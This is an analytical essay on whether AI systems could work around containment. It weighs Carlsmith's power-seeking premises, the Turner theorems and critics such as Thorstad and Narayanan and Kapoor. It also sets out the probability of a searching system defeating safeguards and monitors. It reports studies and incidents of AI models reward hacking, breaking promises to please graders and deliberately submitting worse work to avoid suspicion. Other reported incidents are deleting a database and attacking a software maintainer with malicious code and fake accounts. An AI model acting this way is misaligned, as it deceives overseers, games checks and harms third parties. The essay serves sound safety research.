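Carlsmith's definition excludes the chess engine, which makes plans but models only the board. He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or business strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And they have what he calls strategic awareness, which means that the model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

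In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. This makes sense only if the robot's model includes its own off switch and its options include interfering with it. Engineers have no reason to give a chess machine either, but they give a general assistant a good deal of both, because an assistant that knows nothing about computers, accounts and people is not much use. Eric Drexler's collection of bounded services is meant to provide that usefulness without a general planner.

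The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think that chess misleads people for another reason. Machines win at chess because speed matters so much in the game, and a human partner adds almost nothing, but they argue that few real tasks are like this. Where superhuman speed is necessary, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

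The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, partly by borrowing a joke about whether a machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define, since a snake may be 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good answer to the complaint that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will greatly surpass people at any particular task, which has to be settled task by task. The first premise does not require superhuman ability, since burglars are general optimizers with ordinary human abilities. Experiments are needed to determine how closely current AI systems resemble them.

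### Targets that go wrong

Developers usually train a system on a proxy for what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs.

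The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the argument, accepts that small errors of this kind are likely but points out that most would do little harm. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would strictly be misaligned, but it would have little reason to fight anyone over it. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving people tumours and explained why.

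The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what would guide a system through a long task, since many people can explain why tax fraud is wrong and still commit it. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He says that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to lack the motivation must argue for this rather than assume it. That is fair, but anyone who expects them to have it needs an argument too.

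Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing to remove most badly aimed systems. They argue that if a company's robot ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. They also mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They think systems trained like this to pursue a single score will be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

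Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for systems that fail openly, but less well for a system that passes tests because passing them serves its target, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that testers can examine a system's internals and get help from other AI systems. Even so, the second premise is only about some systems. If 10,000 systems had seriously wrong targets and testing caught 99.9 per cent of them, ten would still get through.

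### Subgoals that suit many targets

The third premise comes from Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea in 2012. A system that runs a warehouse and one that designs vaccines have different goals, but both would probably do better with more computers, and neither can do anything once somebody has switched it off. Staying on is useful to each system only as a way to get its work done, so the premise doesn't require a fear of death.

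Bostrom argues that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim about what would be useful from the claim about what agents will do. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people who want money are content with a salary, and very few want to control the world.

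Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue useful things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He is right that this doesn't follow from their usefulness. But his scruples about stealing from banks come from his other values. A system whose target leaves out fairness and the law lacks those restraints, so how far it would go depends mainly on how well its makers specified the target.

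### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the third premise on a mathematical footing in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a reward, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. They define the power of a state s, as Thorstad sets it out, by

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

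R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can get by starting there. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. E is the average over the rewards the states might have. Power is therefore the agent's ability to do well later, averaged over those possible rewards.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hall with three exits. Shutdown is permanent, and so is the state behind each exit. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state. The hall has a power of 0.75, the average reward of the best of three states. With 99 exits, the hall's power would be 0.99.

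The theorems don't depend on those particular probabilities. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. A patient agent, which cares almost entirely about where it ends up, will enter the hall in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Roughly, if one choice leads to futures that include a copy of everything another choice offers, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying switched on. They also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

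Thorstad objects that the theorems don't support this last step, because an agent that keeps its options open may equally be preparing to harm people or to save the whales. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if one assumes very little about how designers choose an agent's goals, most agents share only a few tendencies: to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people could close off some of an agent's options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

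In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 300 states and the hall still has three exits. The highest reward will then be in Dreamland in 300 out of 303 arrangements, so about 99 per cent of reward functions favour going there. If that result holds for real systems, engineers can make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

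Thorstad's final objection is that counting the bad ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't show how likely they are. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a monster, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If there were more crimes to choose from, there would be more bad arrangements, but he would be no more likely to turn to crime.

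This is a convincing reason not to read "most reward functions" as "most AI systems", because developers don't choose reward functions at random. But it doesn't show that training avoids the bad ones. Dreamland also doesn't undermine the informal argument, since dreaming wouldn't help a system that is trying to design a vaccine. Thorstad's complaint that the theorems concern shutdown rather than conquest matters less for containment, because operators need to know whether a system would try to avoid shutdown. The theorems give operators a reason to investigate that question, but they do little to answer it.

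### When resisting would pay

The fourth premise does not follow from the third alone, because a system may benefit from staying on and still do better by cooperating. Suppose it would achieve 10 units of its target if it evaded its operators, none if they caught it trying, and 6 if it cooperated and they let it carry on after a slight correction. Evasion then has the better average result only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

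A weak system with a bad target might therefore behave just like one with a good target. That makes it easier to contain at first, but years of cooperation may be weak evidence of what it would do if it had a better chance of evading its operators. If the operators are going to erase the system, cooperation achieves nothing for its target, so even a 1 per cent chance of evading them is an improvement. This reasoning assumes that the system weighs such options at all, which a network of trained habits might not do.

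Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They want to prevent capable systems from gaining power. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead assume that a capable system will eventually gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege, which gives each system only the access its task requires. They also want designers to make important actions reversible.

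Customers have a strong reason to give an AI more access than a task requires, because it saves them time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the use of AI for consequential work, and cite hospitals and courts as examples. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals were deliberating over official prediction tools, 76 per cent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. Advice that a doctor can ignore is very different from an agent with its own accounts, but the example shows how easily staff can adopt AI before a careful institution does.

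### A hazard that searches

Suppose that a safeguard stops all but one in every 1,000 of the things that might get past it. A storm or a careless employee tests it without regard to its weak points, so on each occasion it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Some processes can examine many options and then use one that works. If each option has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one among n options is

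1 − 0.999^n

| Options examined | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

By the same formula, the safeguard would also have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent storms. A fast search could make a thousand attempts in an afternoon, but a thousand storms at one a month would take 83 years, and engineers could inspect the damage after each one.

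The figures hold only if the options are independent, examining them takes little effort, and nobody notices the search. The options are often not independent. If the 1,000 options are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea work or fail together, the chance falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. In the extreme case, the safeguard stops either every option or none, so searching doesn't help. But dependence can also make the search more likely to succeed. If exactly one of the 1,000 options works, examining them all is certain to find it.

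Cost matters because it limits the number of options. A process that can afford only 100 has less than a one in ten chance. Being noticed matters even more. Suppose that operators notice a fraction d of the failed attempts and stop the system as soon as they notice one. If p is the chance that any one option works, then the chance of success, however long the system is prepared to continue, is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

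If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the system's chance of succeeding before operators notice a failure is about 9 per cent if they notice one failure in 100, and about 1 per cent if they notice one in ten. Even quite poor monitoring can therefore be very effective against a system that has to make its attempts in the real world.

Operators have nothing to notice when a planner tests options in its own model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose that one option in 1,000 would work, and that the model correctly predicts success for all of those but also wrongly predicts it for one in 100 of the others. The planner's first real attempt then has about a 9 per cent chance of success, which is about 90 times the chance for an option picked at random.

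Backup safeguards still help. If an option has to defeat two independent safeguards at once, and each stops all but one in 1,000 options, only one option in a million will succeed, and a system that examines 5,000 has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one. The protection is much weaker if the system can tell when it has passed the first safeguard, because it can then work on each in turn and will need about 2,000 options on average instead of a million. Cheap combination locks have the same fault. Three dials with ten digits each give 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries.

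Of the usual safety methods, learning from failure loses the most effectiveness against an optimizer. Suppose that ten of 10,000 options would defeat a safeguard, and that engineers fix one of them after an accident. If the hazard is passive and had only that one route, the fix solves the problem. But if a process searches the options by making 5,000 random draws, with repeats allowed, the fix lowers its chance of finding a working route only from 99.3 per cent to 98.9 per cent. Fixing nine of the ten would lower it to 39 per cent. Engineers facing a search therefore have to look for weaknesses before accidents reveal them.

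The fifth premise is correct if the assumptions roughly hold, but it is a matter of degree. When the expected number of successful options is small, the risk is roughly the number examined times the chance that each works. A safeguard that stops all but one in a million options performs about as well against 1,000 options as one that stops all but one in a thousand does against a single option. A safety margin can still protect people from a search if engineers know how large the search will be. They can use weather records to estimate the size of storms, but they have no comparable records for systems more capable than any that have existed.

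### Can ordinary engineering cope?

Computer security has always dealt with people who search for ways past its defenses. If "ordinary safety engineering" includes security, the argument so far may show only that AI systems need protection against attack as well as against accidental failure. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on both traditions. Their safeguards include fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which halt it automatically when some measurement passes a set limit. They also include audits before and during a system's use, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that monitor more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because in most settings the person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

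These methods differ in how well they would withstand a system that searches for ways around them. A circuit breaker trips when the quantity it measures goes too high, so it is little help if a system can cause the same harm while keeping that quantity low. Least privilege removes many routes to harm at once, so nobody has to foresee which one a system would take.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) uses the history of the internet as a precedent. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Years before language models arrived, automatic tools were already far better than unaided humans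 at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders could use them on their own systems first and fix most flaws before anyone else found them.

The two men admit that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Their precedent also involved human attackers, who were usually outside the systems they attacked, whereas an AI agent may already be inside, using a password somebody gave it.

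The AI-as-normal-technology position has moved somewhat since 2025. The original essay held that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discussed, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got past their restrictions, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argued that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. It expressed cautious optimism that control could keep up with capability if companies and governments invested in research, usable tools and better-run organizations.

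Their most recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organization. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent, as is proper governance. The AI Futures Project disputes that control is sufficient without alignment. It also expects AI systems to start improving their successors within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that would overturn any estimate of what they cannot do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology framework is correct unless such a discontinuity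 occurs. The two sides therefore partly agree on what would prove the framework wrong, but disagree about whether to expect it.

The dispute also depends on whether the defenders or the AI systems they are guarding against can find weaknesses faster. If the defenders have equally capable AI systems, they can find and repair many weaknesses first. But the defending systems may share the faults of the systems they watch, especially if one company trained both by the same methods. Both could then fail together, like an alarm and a valve connected to the same sensor. Security engineering has a good record against opponents of roughly human ability, but nobody has tested it against opponents who are much better than the defenders.

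### Harm that needs no goal-seeker

Even if all five premises are true, they may account for only a small part of the harm AI does. An AI system can cause a catastrophe without goals of its own, because people can supply the goals. A government or a criminal gang could decide what to attack, when to act and how to avoid detection, and use the software only for the work it does better than they can. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, doubts that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. It adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

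In such a case, the people and the software together form a general optimizer. They will work around countermeasures, and the calculation about searching applies fully to them. But police can arrest the people, and sanctions can deter them. This kind of harm could also come sooner, because the software must be capable but does not need to plan for itself.

Some large harms might have no planner. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single human or machine is the cause. A market can already overcome obstacles without anyone directing it, and switching off one company's system would not stop a process that many companies sustain. Carlsmith does not dispute such scenarios, since he says he is examining only one version of the worry. But someone who looked only for a machine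 with a bad goal would miss this kind of harm.

A related complaint is that talk of machines with goals lets their makers off too lightly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They want investigators to examine the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. This is a good point about blame, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But it does not make the agents easier to contain. If an agent has learned to get around its safeguards, the company responsible for it also needs different safeguards.

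## Whether current AI systems fail like accidents or like optimizers

Extra safeguards designed for AI systems that work around ordinary ones are worth adding only if AI systems fail in that way, and many of their failures look quite different. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding tool that wiped out a software company's database in 2025 and then generated an apology, and places this among failures that seem random and serve no coherent goal.

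An incident report alone is seldom enough to tell what kind of failure occurred. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the customer records. It may have mistyped a folder's name, a breakdown like a jammed fin on a missile. It may have been freeing disk space without checking what it was deleting, making the loss a side effect, like birds dying downstream of a factory. Training may have given it a habit of deleting any data that makes a test fail, in which case it accurately pursued the wrong target, as a missile does when it follows a flare. Or it may have worked out that the program would pass its tests without the records. In that case, it might have looked for another way to remove them if somebody had locked the folder.

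Repeating a task can help show whether an agent failed by accident or because it was pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that mistypes a name probably won't make the same typo on the next run, but one with the wrong goal should cause much the same damage every time. Hägele and colleagues based a measurement on this difference, in research for a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

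### Two parts of an error

The measurement splits a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its separate answers scatter around their average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, the score is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

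This works for multiple-choice questions if one writes each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Suppose that the right answer is A, out of four options, and that a model answers A half the time and B half the time. Its average answer is (½, ½, 0, 0). The squared distance from there to the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is ¼ + ¼, so bias² is 0.5. Each separate answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5 too, and half of the error is variance. Other patterns of 30 answers give these results:

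| The model's 30 answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D ten times each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model in the bottom row is right nine times out of ten, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. A model that is always wrong, and never settles on one wrong answer, has a much lower one. The measure describes what the errors are made of and ignores how many there are. (The table uses the Brier score, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. Their main results use a version based on logarithms, and all three gave a similar picture.)

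### Exam questions, software repairs and a toy optimizer

The models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. They also tried to repair real software in a test called SWE-bench, and answered questions such as whether they would accept changes to their own objectives. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. In the multiple-choice tests, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

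The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that models made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, this might only reflect difficulty. So the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

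Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Errors can become rarer and less consistent at the same time if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2 while its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

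The researchers looked for this pattern in a simpler setting by training small networks to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer, which resembled Alex Flint's square-root program, moved downhill in steps of a fixed length through a bowl that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The networks learned from records of its steps, written out as digits. They then had to descend from new starting points, predicting each step from where the last one had taken them. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. This suggested to the researchers that networks learn the right objective before they learn to keep to it through a long series of actions.

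Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, reduces their variance but not their bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, so averaging ten answers cut it to about a tenth. Ensembling is little help to an agent that has to act, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged. Increasing the amount of reasoning through the companies' own settings also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

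Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Many wrong answers in an exam probably come from steering badly towards the right target, but the tests gave the models little opportunity to fail in any other way. The right answers were well defined, and the researchers did not think that training had aimed the models at anything much different. Similarly, firing heat-seeking missiles at aircraft that carry no flares would reveal much more about how well the missiles steer than about what they follow. The researchers also warn that where developers do specify an objective badly, the resulting bias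 could come to dominate as the other parts of the error shrink.

### A rock and a very accurate machine

The paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic who writes as RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. At least 99.9 per cent of its error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent on the paper's measure, although it hardly ever goes wrong. If it had a harmful aim, that score would not make it any less dangerous. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, is perfectly coherent by this definition.

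A reader who defended the paper thought rocks were irrelevant because the question is what happens to highly capable systems. This reader argued that a capable machine with a wrong objective should fail consistently, since it would know which action best served that objective and would keep choosing it. In one video game, for example, an agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, and did so whether or not the coin was there. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against a competent machine with the wrong goal, though the same reader called the evidence "extremely weak".

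It is weaker still because a skilled system may have good reasons to vary what it does. Another reader noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A poker player who always bluffed with the same hands would soon run out of money. The measure also compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show how single-minded each attempt is. A burglar who picks a different house every night looks erratic across nights but may carry out each burglary methodically.

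RobertM also objected that the small networks in the toy optimizer experiment had a large bias because they were not good enough to reach the bottom of the bowl, which makes them a poor model of a system that can reach the bottom but is heading somewhere else. The objection seems logically right to me, and it would apply to any experiment that labels all consistent error as misalignment.

 A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may simply have learned the wrong chemistry.

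The paper's case is partly theoretical. Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems, which move from state to state under some rule. They point out that only a vanishingly small share of such systems optimize a fixed objective, so producing one should take considerable effort. RobertM quotes the reply that systems which write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet training produces them. Rarity matters little when companies search hard for the rare thing, and they are certainly searching for systems that can stay on course through long tasks.

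The comparison of short and long attempts has a different weakness: the questions themselves could explain the result. A short argument that sounds plausible may support only one or two of the four options, while a long one can end up at any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more no matter who was answering. The experiment cannot rule this out, so it establishes that answers vary more when attempts are longer, but not that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

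Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, they wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe what they measured more precisely. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt are related. They also agreed that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence. They have since changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper's abstract. In the blog post, they had called the results evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and they now call them "a piece of evidence".

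### From one hour to 27

The models in the study were among the best available in the summer of 2025, so they are old by the field's standards. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, double roughly every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

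Suppose that errors are scattered, equally likely in every minute of a task, and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. A model that finishes one-hour tasks half the time then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of making an uncorrected error each minute. To finish 27-hour tasks half the time, that chance has to fall to about 0.04 per cent. Either the newer models make far fewer errors or they notice and repair more of them.

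Long time horizons are compatible with the finding about error-incoherence, which concerns only failed attempts. METR's figure is a success rate, so it doesn't show whether the failures in the other half of the attempts were random or had a pattern, and it doesn't show anything about targets. But it does weaken the inference that errors are harmless because they are scattered, since a system that can keep working toward a goal for the equivalent of three working days could also work that long toward the wrong one.

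### Pleasing the grader

Experiments that try to separate two possible targets give better evidence about which one a model pursues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, usually according to an automatic grader. The score is a proxy for what users and developers want, so a model might learn to pursue the score instead. Nobody can see the difference as long as the grader rewards the right things.

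Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, forced the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and training manuals. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

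gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it follows the users' preference. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a model might reasonably infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Giving users the opposite preference separates the two, just as a flare dropped far from an aircraft shows whether a missile is following heat or the aircraft itself.

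The researchers applied the method to a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, at four stages of its training. For each stage they made 36 altered copies, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

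Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, a supervisor gets the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its work. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finished tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swaps their preferences.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
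|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a transcript from late in training, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader only runs tests on the code. It made the promise and then used the tool. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives another example. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

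The steering worked in all of these cases. The late model broke its promise because of what it believed the grader wanted, and kept it when that belief was different. In this respect it was more flexible than a heat-seeking missile, which follows heat regardless of any written information. But the tests offered only a few courses of action, and the researchers did not block one to see whether the model would find another. The results therefore fall somewhere between a fixed routine with a wrong target and flexible pursuit of such a target.

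Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, and in most tests the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. They also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood Research had independently noticed that the first model learned to cheat more readily.

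The main trend still comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training a model on fictional documents may also change more than the intended belief. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get the method right, so they had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to work properly. Until somebody finds out which, it would be rash to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3.

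### Why varied training might favour it

There is a theoretical reason to expect the effect in training runs that cover many kinds of task and not in those that cover few. A habit that earns reward in one kind of task is useless in most others, whereas working out what the grader rewards is useful in nearly all of them. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, each specialized habit can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, each habit can earn reward in only 10, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn reward in all 10,000. Internal search had an advantage over habits in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model for much the same reason.

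*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that even if a system hardly ever reasons about reward at the start, enough variety in its training can make such reasoning dominant by the end. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more variety it takes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, offers a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

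Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, provided that the graders reward it. Variety can explain why a general strategy replaces a collection of habits, but whether that strategy is good or bad must depend on something else, such as how often the graders reward work that no user would want. The theory is also about the chance that a trait spreads, so it cannot identify the trait behind any particular failure.

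### Cheating that depends on the setting

Some of the cheating that developers already see fits this account. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists models that write the expected answers into their code, train on the test questions or play down problems with their work. It calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to the pursuit of a good score. A model that writes in the expected answers whenever it sees a test may just have a bad habit. More elaborate cheating is harder to explain as a habit. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set.

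Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes another case. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Unlike a missile, which has no variable for the radar crew, the model took into account the people who might look at the result. This is one of the clearest examples of the fourth kind of failure, though a single transcript can't show how often such failures happen.

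An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can learn a wrong target but pursue it only in certain settings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. But it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when somebody encouraged it to. On questions unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model.

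The exception was that the researchers could get Hacker Opus to do the things it had refused to do by telling it that a grader would score the result and making the grader plainly visible. This resembles a heat-seeking missile that flies normally until something hot crosses its view. The finding is reassuring to the extent that ordinary work has no graders, but many jobs for AI agents closely resemble graded tasks, with tests to pass and a supervisor who checks the result. The experiment cannot establish how a model trained in the usual way would behave in those jobs.

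### An attack during a test

The most serious of these failures happened outside a simulation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on computer security tasks. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

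Neither a random slip nor a side effect would explain this, because the attack took several steps that make sense only together. The maintainer was blocking what the model was trying to do, and the model tried to change the maintainer's mind by deceit. Of the four cases, the general optimizer is by far the closest match. The behaviour also partly supports the fourth premise of the argument about containment, that some systems will work around whatever stands in their way. The support is only partial because the obstacle was an outsider rather than an operator trying to switch the model off, and because the testers had set the model a task that involved attacking something.

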